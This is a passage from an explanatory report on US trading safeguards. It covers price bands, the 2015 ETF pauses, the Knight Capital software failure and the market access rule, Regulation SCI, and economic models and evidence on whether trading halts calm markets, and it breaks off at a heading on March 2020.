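Price bands for shares above $3 are 5% for companies in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 and for heavily traded exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, because a move of a few cents is a large percentage of their price. For the 5% group, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

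If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, a band of 5% either side runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If a faulty program sells the share until it has used up the offers to buy at $24.90, $24.50 and $24, the exchanges will match its further orders at prices down to $23.75 and no lower. When the best offer to sell is exactly $23.75, the share enters a *limit state*, in which anyone may still buy at that price. If buyers take the shares on offer, or the seller cancels, within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction, which gathers orders and matches as many as possible at a single price. The same steps apply at $26.25 when the price rises too fast. Under these rules Accenture's shares, which had just traded near $40, could not have traded below about $38 without a new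 reference price.

Trading in a share can also stall without the price reaching the edge of the band. If the best offer to buy in this example is $23.50, below the band, and the best offer to sell is $26, inside it, the two sides are too far apart to trade. Under the plan, this is a straddle state, and the main exchange may pause trading but does not have to.

The band moves with the share's recent average price, so it limits how fast a share can fall but not how far. If a share falls by a steady 1% a minute, its five-minute average trails the latest price by about 2.5%. The rules on updating the band can add roughly 1.5 percentage points to that gap, which still leaves the price inside a 5% band. After half an hour the share would have lost about a quarter of its value without entering a limit state. On 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC and SEC, the Dow was already about 2.5% below its previous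 close by 2:30 p.m. and about 9% below it at the day's low, around 2:47. Between those times it fell by an average of roughly 0.4 percentage points a minute, though much faster towards the end. LULD would have stopped the one-cent trades, but it might have let through much of the general fall. Only the market-wide circuit breaker limits a fall of that kind, and it takes effect only when the S&P 500 has lost 7%.

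### The morning of 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the bands came on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after falls at home and abroad. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), of the fund manager BlackRock, called it the first real chance to judge the reforms that followed the flash crash. BlackRock was not a neutral observer, because it sells exchange-traded funds, which had the most trouble.

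Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) rules paused trading 1,278 times on August 24, 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), an average of more than three each. The other 220 were in shares and other securities. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a 2016 study by SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 ETFs, or 19.2%.

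Funds suffered most partly because traders could not tell what they were worth. Nearly half of the shares that the funds held did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened, because the exchange's safeguards against disorderly openings held them back. If a fund owns shares in 100 companies and only 55 of them are trading, a market maker has to guess the value of the other 45, and it cannot sell their shares to protect itself if it buys the fund. It will therefore offer a very low price, or none. The fund's price drops to the edge of its band and trading pauses. Five minutes later the fund reopens with much the same uncertainty, and the price may drop again. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that some of these products had traded far below the value of their assets, Markets Media reported.

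Delayed openings and LULD pauses thus made things worse together, though each worked roughly as its designers intended. Delayed openings contributed more than LULD pauses, which affected far fewer ordinary shares. But delayed openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently even though every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time.

Gerig and Murphy looked for other causes by comparing the morning with the four previous Mondays for 926 funds. For each characteristic, they sorted the funds into quarters and compared the top quarter with the bottom one.

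- Funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest.
- Funds whose order books had thinned the most were five times as likely to pause.
- Funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause.

Sellers who want to get out of US shares quickly would naturally choose funds that follow the whole market, and these funds had heavier selling and thinner order books. Gerig and Murphy still found a link with the S&P 500 after allowing for both, which suggested that their analysis was missing some factor. Part of it may be delayed openings, which the study did not measure. A fund's size and usual trading volume, which investors might take as signs of safety, did not predict whether its trading would pause.

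The changes that followed dealt mainly with repeated pauses. The twelfth amendment, which the SEC approved in January 2017, keeps a pause in force until the main exchange has reopened the share. It also bars other trading venues from resuming without a price band. The main exchanges changed their auctions so that they could extend a pause when buyers and sellers were still too far apart. The data processors needed new software, and in August 2017 the exchanges postponed the start to the end of November, more than two years after the event.

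The exchanges later dropped the double-width bands that had applied in the first 15 minutes of trading. Of the 231 funds in the study that paused in 2015, 180 first paused in those 15 minutes. In a similar opening, today's narrower bands would prevent more trades at bad prices but would probably also cause more pauses.

### The record in 2025

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, run the plan and report on it each year. The table compares their figures for 2024 and 2025.

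| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +18% |

In 2025, about nine out of ten limit states ended within 15 seconds without a pause. The 15-second wait therefore filters out most brief disturbances, which the 2010 rule could not do. The median day had 37 pauses among almost 11,000 securities. About 65% of all pauses were in shares of companies outside the main indices that cost at least $3, although such shares made up only 41% of securities. The thousand or so largest companies together had less than one pause every two days.

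The LULD Plan Operating Committee, made up of the people who run the system, reached the modest conclusion that the bands needed no recalibration. Its figures count how often the bands took effect, but they do not show why that number rose or how far a price would have fallen without a pause, which academic studies of halts try to determine. The group with the most pauses had more of them than in 2024, although its prices were no more volatile on average.

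### Failures at the opening and in the bands themselves

Two later incidents started in the systems the bands depend on. In one, on 24 January 2023, the NYSE skipped its opening auctions in many shares. Prices of some large companies jumped or plunged within minutes, and LULD paused dozens of shares. The exchange traced the fault to a manual error involving its backup system and cancelled trades in about 250 securities. The bands slowed the damage but could not prevent it, because they take their first reference price of the day from the main exchange's opening, the step that had failed.

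On 3 June 2024 the processor that calculates price bands for NYSE-listed shares had a problem, possibly from new software, that triggered false trading pauses in as many as 40 securities. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed above $600,000, appeared to trade at $185.10. The operators switched to a backup site that still ran the older software, and the exchange cancelled the trades. In both incidents people had to undo what the automatic protection had failed to stop or had caused. Neither spread beyond the shares concerned, so both count as bounded failures, but the second could not have happened without a rule written after an earlier failure.

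### Bands for overnight trading

LULD covers only regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In 2026 the exchanges extended price bands to overnight hours, before any national exchange had traded overnight. Several exchanges had received permission to open for 23 hours a day, five days a week, and on 27 May they asked for temporary bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) records that the SEC received no public comments and approved the request on 5 August.

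The overnight version is much cruder than the daytime one, as the example of a large company's share at $25 shows.

| | Regular hours | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Reference price | average of the last five minutes | closing price, and last full-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. |
| Width | 5% | 20% |
| During the session | band moves with the price | band stays fixed |
| Price reaches the edge | 15-second limit state, then a pause | no trades beyond the edge, no automatic pause |
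| Band for a $25 share | $23.75 to $26.25 | $20 to $30 |

The overnight bands use two reference prices because companies often publish news after the close. If the share closes at $25 and good results lift it to $28 by 7:45 p.m., the lower limit is 20% below $25, or $20, and the upper limit is 20% above $28, or $33.60. For shares that close at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 from its reference price. A $2 share therefore has an upper limit of $5 and a lower limit below zero, so it could still fall to a cent overnight.

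The exchanges left out automatic pauses because they expect too few traders at night for a proper reopening auction. The main exchange may instead halt a share at its discretion, and the halt lasts until the session ends. No bands apply from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m., because companies often announce results then and the exchanges wanted prices to adjust freely.

The 20% figure comes from private trading venues that already operate at night and had adopted such bands themselves. Using data from one of them, Blue Ocean, the exchanges estimated that on an average day the bands would have affected no S&P 500 shares and about one other security, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The exchanges acknowledged that the data leave out orders Blue Ocean rejected for falling outside its own bands, so they used trades more than 18% away from the last price as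 a stand-in.

Overnight trading is still small but growing fast. It made up 0.9% of US share volume in August 2026, and its average daily volume was up 359% from a year earlier, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*. Bands could matter more as it grows, and the exchanges justified them partly by the risk of sudden price moves like those of the flash crash. The overnight bands are a rare case of authorities applying a lesson from an old failure to new conditions before anything went wrong on an exchange. However, the LULD Plan group noted in its letter to the SEC that overnight trading could begin without them. The exchanges also expect to replace them in 2027, once they have data, with bands that move and may be narrower.

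The overnight session had not begun by 3 December 2026. On that date, *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) listed five exchanges with conditional approval to start on Sunday 6 December. The plan's operators will report quarterly on the overnight bands, starting with the first full quarter of trading.

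## Controls on trading firms and exchange systems around Knight Capital

Price bands act at the exchange, after an order has arrived. The SEC also wrote rules for the brokers that send orders and for the computer systems that exchanges run. It adopted the market access rule, which covers brokers, in November 2010. Knight Capital, one of the largest US brokers, had been required to comply with that rule for about a year when it suffered its loss on 1 August 2012. Regulation SCI, which covers exchanges' systems, came after the loss and does not cover brokers like Knight.

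### Why the SEC wrote the market access rule

Only members can send orders to a US exchange, and the members are brokers, so everyone else has to trade through one. By 2009 many fast traders wanted to avoid the delay this caused. Under an arrangement called sponsored access, a broker let a customer use its identification code to send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's systems. The broker remained legally responsible for every trade. Traders called the arrangement naked access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites one estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of US share trading. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

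The SEC gave the example of a customer's algorithm that could send 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 a share, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The actual errors up to then had been much smaller. On 30 September 2008 Google's shares fell by as much as 93% after one firm sent a flood of mistaken orders. In September 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker, whose trades it handled, went far beyond its credit limits. In January 2010 mistaken trades drove shares in the chip designer Rambus down by about 35%, and exchanges cancelled the trades.

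The SEC proposed the market access rule that same month, more than three months before the flash crash. When it adopted the rule in November, it cited the crash as an example of how quickly a price shock can spread. The rule is therefore only partly a response to past incidents. The SEC was responding to small errors and to a practice it considered dangerous, and it wanted to prevent a much larger failure that had not yet happened. Critics of rulemaking after disasters usually ask for this kind of foresight, so the rule's later record is a useful test of whether foresight is enough.

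### What the rule requires

Under the market access rule, a broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must block any order that would exceed these limits before it reaches an exchange. The systems must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC's example of such a mistake was someone who wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types in 2 shares at $2,000.

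Credit and capital limits apply to orders sent, not only to completed trades, because a fast program can run up a huge exposure before anyone has counted the trades. Some traders cancel most of their orders, so a broker may count only part of the value of orders it estimates are unlikely to trade, provided it keeps checking those estimates. If a customer with a $1 million limit trades on five exchanges, the broker can divide the limit into $200,000 for each. It may not then raise the limit on one exchange on the grounds that the customer has not used the others.

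Brokers must keep the controls under their own direct command, with narrow exceptions for sharing tasks with another broker. They must keep a written description of the controls and review the controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but sets no numerical limits. Each broker chooses its own, since a firm that serves small investors needs different limits from one that serves high-frequency traders. A capital limit can limit the damage to the market, but only if the broker builds it, sets it at a sensible level and connects it to the system that sends orders.

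Several commenters on the draft rule thought it should concentrate on naked access, where the risk was greatest. The SEC refused, because software can also fail when a broker trades for itself or handles customers' orders in the ordinary way. The narrower rule would not have covered the faulty system at Knight, because it was Knight's own. Other commenters, including several large banks, wanted exchanges to do some of the checks so that every order would be treated the same way. The SEC allowed exchanges to add their own checks but gave brokers the main responsibility.

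### How Knight's software failed

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. It sent many of its orders through SMARS, an automatic router that split each order into smaller ones for whichever trading venues had shares available. Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back nine years.

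SMARS still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending small orders once it had filled the original order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In 2012 Knight's programmers reused the signal that had switched on Power Peg to switch on the new function, and they meant to delete the old code at the same time.

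From 27 July Knight installed the new code on its SMARS servers in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

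Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth, the reused signal started Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, the old code would send orders for 100 shares at a time and continue after the fifth, because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer's order was complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

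Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The signal then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

In 45 minutes, while processing 212 small customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders that led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The 4 million figure is the number of trades in the SEC's findings, though some summaries give it as the number of orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

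### Which requirements Knight breached

The SEC matched nearly every stage of the failure to a requirement of the market access rule.

| What Knight did or failed to do | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| Missed a server when installing code, with no second check, and left old code on live servers without retesting it | A system of controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access |
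| Did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Automatic rejection of mistaken and duplicate orders |
| Did not connect its accounts or its risk monitor to the sending of orders | Automatic rejection of orders beyond a preset capital limit |
| Gave staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | A system of controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access |
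| Kept an incomplete and partly inaccurate description of its controls | A written description of the controls |
| Never considered in its reviews that the router might malfunction | A review of the controls at least once a year |
| Had its chief executive certify that it had "processes" to comply | Certification that the controls themselves complied |

The biggest reason the error became a disaster was that Knight's limits were not linked to its orders. The unwanted trades collected in an internal account that had a limit of $2 million. Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the opening, but PMON, the monitor they were watching, could not stop orders. It also sent no alerts, lagged when trading was heavy, and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them from memory.

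Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second if they grew evenly. At that pace the account would have reached its limit in about one second. A much looser limit of, say, $200 million for the whole firm, connected to the router, would have stopped the orders after about 80 seconds. With losses in the same proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million. By these rough figures, a damage limit that was already compulsory could have prevented most of the loss, even though nobody had foreseen the fault.

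SMARS had one price control, which kept an order's price within 9.5% of the best available quote. It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as the 212 orders were. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. The LULD bands, which began the following April, would have slowed such moves, but they do not limit how many shares a firm can buy by mistake.

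Knight's own staff eventually stopped the router, because no automatic safeguard had. Knight bore most of the loss, although the router's orders led some other investors to trade at worse prices. The firm then had trouble meeting the SEC's minimum capital requirement for brokers, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO. The damage might have spread further if Knight had owed more to others, or if the malfunction had lasted until the afternoon.

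Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its backup systems, one trading desk was still using the test data on Monday morning and quoted prices based on it. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for changes designed only "to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Ten months later a different system failed for a different reason, and Knight still had no general limit to contain it. This is a clear case of fixing one cause at a time, though inside a firm rather than at a regulator.

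On 16 October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Exchanges had already brought cases under the rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Nasdaq brought one against Jefferies in 2011, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange brought one against Woodmere Trading in September 2012.

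The SEC dated Knight's violations back to 14 July 2011, the first day brokers had to comply with the market access rule. The rule relied heavily on firms to assess their own controls, and Knight's assessment was wrong for a year. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking which controls were missing. The chief executive believed he was certifying full compliance, and the SEC found that the certification's faulty wording was unintentional. An annual certification can show who is responsible, but it does not reveal gaps that the staff preparing it have missed.

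The SEC's market access rule already required automatic capital limits, and Knight failed to comply. The rule does not mention installing code, retesting old code or having a second technician check the work, so on these points the SEC relied on the broad duty to have a reasonable system of controls. WilmerHale observed that the SEC's findings resembled the requirements it had just proposed for exchanges in Regulation SCI. Brokers had no such detailed rule on software, so Knight had to work out for itself which controls it needed.

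### Regulation SCI and the failures behind it

For more than twenty years before 2014, the SEC oversaw exchanges' computer systems through a voluntary programme, the Automation Review Policy, based on policy statements from 1989 and 1991. Staff inspected systems in nine areas, such as capacity, security and emergency planning, and made recommendations, but could not compel anyone to follow them. In 2004 Congress's auditors found that some participants had not properly acted on the recommendations, and advised the SEC to make the standards compulsory. The SEC proposed compulsory standards only in March 2013, after a series of public failures.

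In 2012 technical problems disrupted two initial public offerings, first that of BATS, itself an exchange operator, and then Facebook's on Nasdaq. UBS attributed a loss of $356 million to the Facebook offering, and Nasdaq set up a $62 million programme to compensate its members. Knight also claimed a loss of $30 million to $35 million from the offering, less than three months before its own software failed.

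More failures followed while the SEC was considering comments on its proposal, according to the SEC's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014).

- On 25 April 2013 a software fault delayed the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange by more than three hours.
- On 22 August 2013 Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed shares for more than three hours. Another exchange, NYSE Arca, had repeatedly connected to and disconnected from the processor that combines Nasdaq share quotes, and had sent it quotes with wrong symbols. The flood of messages exceeded the processor's capacity, and a software flaw prevented the backup from taking over.
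- On 1 November 2013 Nasdaq's options market stopped for more than five hours because its system could not cope with a surge in orders.
- On 7 November 2013 the brokerage industry's regulator halted trading in all shares that trade outside exchanges for more than three and a half hours, after a network failure cut off their quotes.

These failures interrupted trading instead of sending prices to absurd levels, so price bands could not help. Regulation SCI addresses this kind of failure. It applies to exchanges, clearinghouses, the brokerage industry's regulator, the processors that combine market data, and the larger alternative trading systems, which are private venues that match orders outside an exchange. Such a venue is covered if, for example, it handles at least 1% of the value of all trading in US-listed shares in four of the previous six months. The SEC had estimated that its proposal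 would cover 44 organisations.

An organisation under Regulation SCI must have written policies to keep its systems reliable, secure and large enough for the trading they handle. When something fails, it must start to correct the problem, tell the SEC and, in many cases, tell its members. Qualified, objective people must review the systems at least once a year. The organisation must also test its backup plans with selected members, jointly with the other organisations under the regulation. Those plans must aim to resume trading by the next business day after a widespread disruption and to restore the most critical systems within two hours.

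Most of these duties apply whatever the cause of a failure. Testing a backup prepares an exchange for a flood, a power cut or a software fault, so the regulation mainly helps organisations recover, though the yearly reviews may also catch some faults beforehand. The SEC acknowledged that no measure could eliminate every failure. It also dropped parts of its proposal after criticism of the cost. For example, the proposal would have required exchanges to notify the SEC 30 days before each important change to their systems, but the final rule let them report such changes quarterly.

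Failures have continued under Regulation SCI. The New York Stock Exchange was subject to it in 2023, when a mistake with a backup system caused the exchange to skip its opening auctions. The regulation requires exchanges to test that kind of system. The processor that issued faulty price bands in 2024 was also subject to the regulation, though in that case the backup worked. These cases don't show how many other failures the regulation has prevented.

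### Why the regulation left out brokers

Regulation SCI would not have covered Knight's router. It applies to a broker only if the broker runs a large enough alternative trading system, and then only to that system. The adopting release shows that the SEC chose this limit deliberately. Several commenters had asked for broader coverage, and the New York Stock Exchange proposed including brokers that match customers' orders themselves. ITG, which ran an alternative trading system, wanted the regulation to cover fewer organisations. But it also called the proposal arbitrary for including venues like its own while omitting market makers and firms that route orders, whose failures it thought could do more harm. KCG, the company formed from Knight and GETCO, also argued for a narrower regulation.

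The SEC answered that it was better to start with the most important parts of the market and expand gradually from the organisations that had already taken part in the voluntary programme. It also noted that the market access rule dealt with the main danger from brokers, which is that errors spread when their orders enter the market. This argument was reasonable, since a capital limit that worked would have contained Knight's loss without any rule on testing, but it relied on brokers to follow a rule that Knight had just broken. The SEC said it might extend the requirements to other brokers later.

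In 2023 the SEC proposed updating the duties under Regulation SCI and extending the regulation to the largest brokers, which would probably have included a firm with Knight's old share of trading. The SEC never adopted the proposal and withdrew it on 12 June 2025, together with thirteen others from the previous administration, according to the law firm Proskauer. Any new attempt must begin with a fresh proposal and another round of public comment. Thirteen years after Knight's loss, US brokers still had no detailed federal rule on how to test and install trading software, so regulators had to rely on the general wording of the market access rule.

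### Later failures under rules already in force

Knight's large and widely known loss gave other brokers good reason to check their own limits, but at least one large broker did not. In September 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for breaking the market access rule. The law firm Cadwalader's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016) summarises the case. Merrill's mistaken orders disrupted the market at least fifteen times between late 2012 and mid-2014, causing what the SEC called "mini-flash crashes". The disruptions began within months of Knight's loss and continued after Knight had paid its penalty.

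Unlike Knight, Merrill Lynch had limits that could block orders, but it had set some of them so high that they were useless. A cap of one million shares per order, for example, can't catch a mistake in a stock that normally trades 50,000 shares a day. Some trading desks lacked adequate limits. The SEC also faulted the firm's bond controls, its reviews and its chief executive's certification. It had faulted Knight on several of the same points three years earlier.

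A similar problem appeared in London on 2 May 2022. A trader at Citigroup meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the order wrongly and created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in pieces over the rest of the day. Before the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges, about 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Share indices in several countries fell sharply for a few minutes.

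In May 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London business a total of £61.6 million. A trader who entered a mistaken basket of orders had been able to dismiss a long list of pop-up warnings without scrolling down to read them all. Citigroup had no absolute block that would have rejected the whole basket, and its monitoring staff were slow to act on alerts. UK rules already required firms that trade by algorithm to have effective controls against mistaken orders. As at Merrill Lynch, some of the controls worked, but the firm had set them up with gaps.

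In 2010, trading in single shares had no price limit, and the SEC could close that gap by writing one. Knight, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were already subject to a suitable rule, and another rule with the same aim would probably have failed too. Someone had to find the firms' defective controls before an error exposed them, but in all three cases regulators brought charges only after the errors had affected the markets.

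Part of the explanation is that an exchange applies price bands to every order it receives, so a careless broker cannot leave them out. The market access rule instead relies on each broker to build its own limits, choose their levels and judge whether they are good enough. That makes the rule more adaptable, but one firm's neglect can leave a gap that nobody outside the firm sees. The exchange-level checks that some commenters asked for in 2010 would have been cruder, because an exchange sees only the orders sent to it, not the broker's whole position, but they would not have depended on Knight's own engineers.

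Larger fines may not solve the problem. Knight's $12 million penalty was under 3% of what the error cost it, so avoiding such a loss was already a far stronger reason than the fine to connect its limits to its router, but its reviewers had never asked what would happen if the router failed.

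## Models and trading data on whether halts calm markets

A working limit inside Knight Capital would have blocked the orders that ruined it. A trading halt works less directly, because it stops everyone for a while and its effect on prices depends on how traders use the pause and what they did when they saw it coming. Economists have modelled both behaviours and tested the models on the few halts that have occurred. Their results bear on the third premise of the optimistic argument, that new rules are part of the reason later failures stayed bounded.

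### Why a pause might bring buyers back

*Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) traces crashes to a weakness in the orders that traders can send. A market order trades at once, but the sender doesn't know the price in advance. A limit order sets the worst price the sender will accept, but the sender has to choose it before knowing what everyone else wants to do.

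Neither drawback matters much on a quiet day. But suppose a share last traded at $95 amid heavy selling, and a fund thinks it is worth $97. If the price is jumping about, a market order to buy might go through at $99. A limit order at $95 will probably trade only if the selling continues, perhaps because of bad news that the fund hasn't heard. So the fund may sensibly wait. If most buyers do the same, the price falls well below what they think the share is worth. A halt gives them time to find out how much is for sale and come back. Greenwald and Stein claimed only that properly designed halts "may help".

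Their case assumes that crash prices are wrong and that better-informed buyers would correct them. If shares are falling because companies are worth less, a pause only delays the fall. Time to think also doesn't always supply the missing information. Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002), in *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*, ran laboratory markets whose participants did not know whether others had private information about the asset. In the periods when nobody had any, halts failed to restrain unjustified price moves. Participants seem to have taken the moves as a sign that somebody had private information. Laboratory markets are much simpler than an exchange, but real traders also have to guess whether others know more than they do when a price suddenly drops.

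### Why a nearby threshold might speed up selling

The main argument against halts is that they can make prices move more in the minutes before they begin, which is called the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models investors who have to trade for their own reasons but can choose when. If they fear that the market will close, they trade earlier than they otherwise would, and prices move more as a result.

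Suppose a share closed at $100 yesterday, now stands at $94, and will stop trading at $93. Twenty funds are each selling 1,000 shares a minute, and buyers are taking all 20,000 without any change in price. Ten of the funds fear a halt and decide to sell in the next five minutes what they had planned to sell over the next half hour. Total sales rise to 70,000 shares a minute, which over five minutes is 250,000 more than buyers were ready to take. If every extra 100,000 shares lowers the price by 50 cents, the price falls by $1.25, enough to reach $93. Trading stops, although nobody has learned anything new about the share and the funds want to sell no more of it than before.

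The threshold can also affect prices through borrowing. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, began with a market that has nothing wrong with it. Two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists, disagree about how much a share will pay at the end of the day. Optimists borrow to buy more shares and adjust their holdings as news arrives. Without a halt, the price is a weighted average of what the two groups think the share is worth:

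1 ÷ price = (optimists' share of wealth ÷ optimists' valuation) + (pessimists' share of wealth ÷ pessimists' valuation)

If optimists value the share at $99, pessimists value it at $93, and each group has half the wealth, the price is about $96. If a rule closes the market for the day at $93, an optimist who has borrowed cannot sell after the closure if the news gets worse, and so might be unable to repay. Optimists therefore have to repay their loans by the time the market closes, and the price has to fall to what pessimists will pay for the shares, however little wealth the pessimists have. News that would have left the price at about $96 without the rule now takes it to $93 and closes the market.

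The formula also explains why the threshold adds more volatility when the pessimists are poorer, a result that surprised Chen and his co-authors. If the pessimists hold only a tenth of the wealth, the price without a halt would be about $98.40, so the rule changes the price by more than $5 instead of about $3.

In the model, optimists start to cut their borrowing well before the closure, which lowers prices throughout the day. Volatility rises as the threshold gets closer, and the price is more likely to reach it within a given time than it would be without the rule. The rule makes the very largest daily price ranges rarer but medium-sized ones more common. Ulmann (2019), in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, used different mathematics and also found that a threshold's existence alone draws the price towards it.

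Chen and colleagues therefore warned that a regulator who studies price falls from years without a halt rule will underestimate how often the rule will take effect. In 2021, the New York Stock Exchange used the number of 7% falls since 1962 to argue that halts would stay rare. No threshold existed at 7% for most of those years, so by Chen and colleagues' reasoning the count is probably too low to predict how often halts will occur.

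The model's negative finding on halts depends on its assumptions. In the model, the market stays closed until the final payment, whereas the first American halt lasts 15 minutes. The modeled market also has no faults, so a halt can only do harm, and Chen and his co-authors presented the model as a way to measure costs. The later version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), found that halts can make investors as a whole either better or worse off. A review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that most models find any stoppage worse than unimpeded trading, but that comparison matters only if trading would have kept working without a halt.

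### Why the right threshold varies

If halts both help and harm, their effect should depend on where the threshold lies. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a market crash to a bank run. In its two-period model, a shock in either period may force investors to sell for cash. Each sale lowers the price for the next seller, so even without a shock, some investors sell in the first period to avoid selling after others if one comes later. This early selling is wasteful if the shock never arrives. An ideal halt would stop only these sellers, but a regulator cannot tell them from investors who need the money.

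The best threshold then depends on which kind of seller is more likely. When many investors probably need cash now, the threshold should be loose so that they can sell. When a shock is fairly likely to come later, it should be tight, because much of the current selling is a pointless race. But when a later shock is possible but unlikely, a very tight threshold encourages the race, because it limits what an early seller can lose by selling for no reason. Most investors would hesitate to join a crowd of needless sellers that could push the price from $100 to $88, but if trading stops at $95, selling early costs them at most $5. Bongaerts and his co-authors thought this was consistent with the failure of China's circuit breaker in 2016.

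Chen took a similar view of China. He said in an MIT Sloan interview, reported in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that a country whose shares are normally more volatile needs a wider threshold. He also argued that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. This would avoid halting a market that is merely reacting to bad news, but it would be much less predictable than a fixed rule, since officials would have to recognise disorder within minutes.

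### The order books of October 1997

The first market-wide halt in the United States, on 27 October 1997, let economists see whether buyers do return. In *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000) reconstructed the order books of 100 New York Stock Exchange stocks for the days around the halt. For each half hour, they estimated which limit orders were waiting and at what prices, then compared the results with those for the same days of the week in July and September.

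Until the halt, investors had about as many orders waiting as on ordinary days, even though the Dow had fallen 350 points, so the market was not short of buyers. The exchange kept accepting orders during the 30-minute halt, but few arrived. The number of shares in waiting buy orders fell by just under 2%, and the number of stocks with no waiting buy orders rose from 4 to 15. Goldstein and Kavajecz found no evidence that the halt had attracted buyers. They could not tell whether traders had chosen to stay away or did not know that they could still send orders.

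The shortage came on the next day, as the average gaps between the best buying and selling prices show.

| | Gap between investors' waiting limit orders | Gap between the prices quoted on the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 27 October | $0.75 | $0.22 |
| Tuesday 28 October | $2.90 | $0.25 |
| Wednesday 29 October | $0.57 | $0.25 |

Many of Monday's orders had expired at the close, and their owners did not replace them on Tuesday morning. Specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading, kept the gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrow with help from floor brokers. Exchanges no longer have specialists, so a similar withdrawal of orders today might do more damage.

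The Dow rose 337 points on Tuesday, but thin order books make it harder to tell whether the pause had restored confidence. Investors had left so few sell orders near the current price that buying pushed prices up quickly, which Goldstein and Kavajecz offered as part of the explanation for the rebound. With only one event to study, they could not say whether investors had withdrawn because of Monday's fall or because they feared another halt.

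### The halts of March 2020

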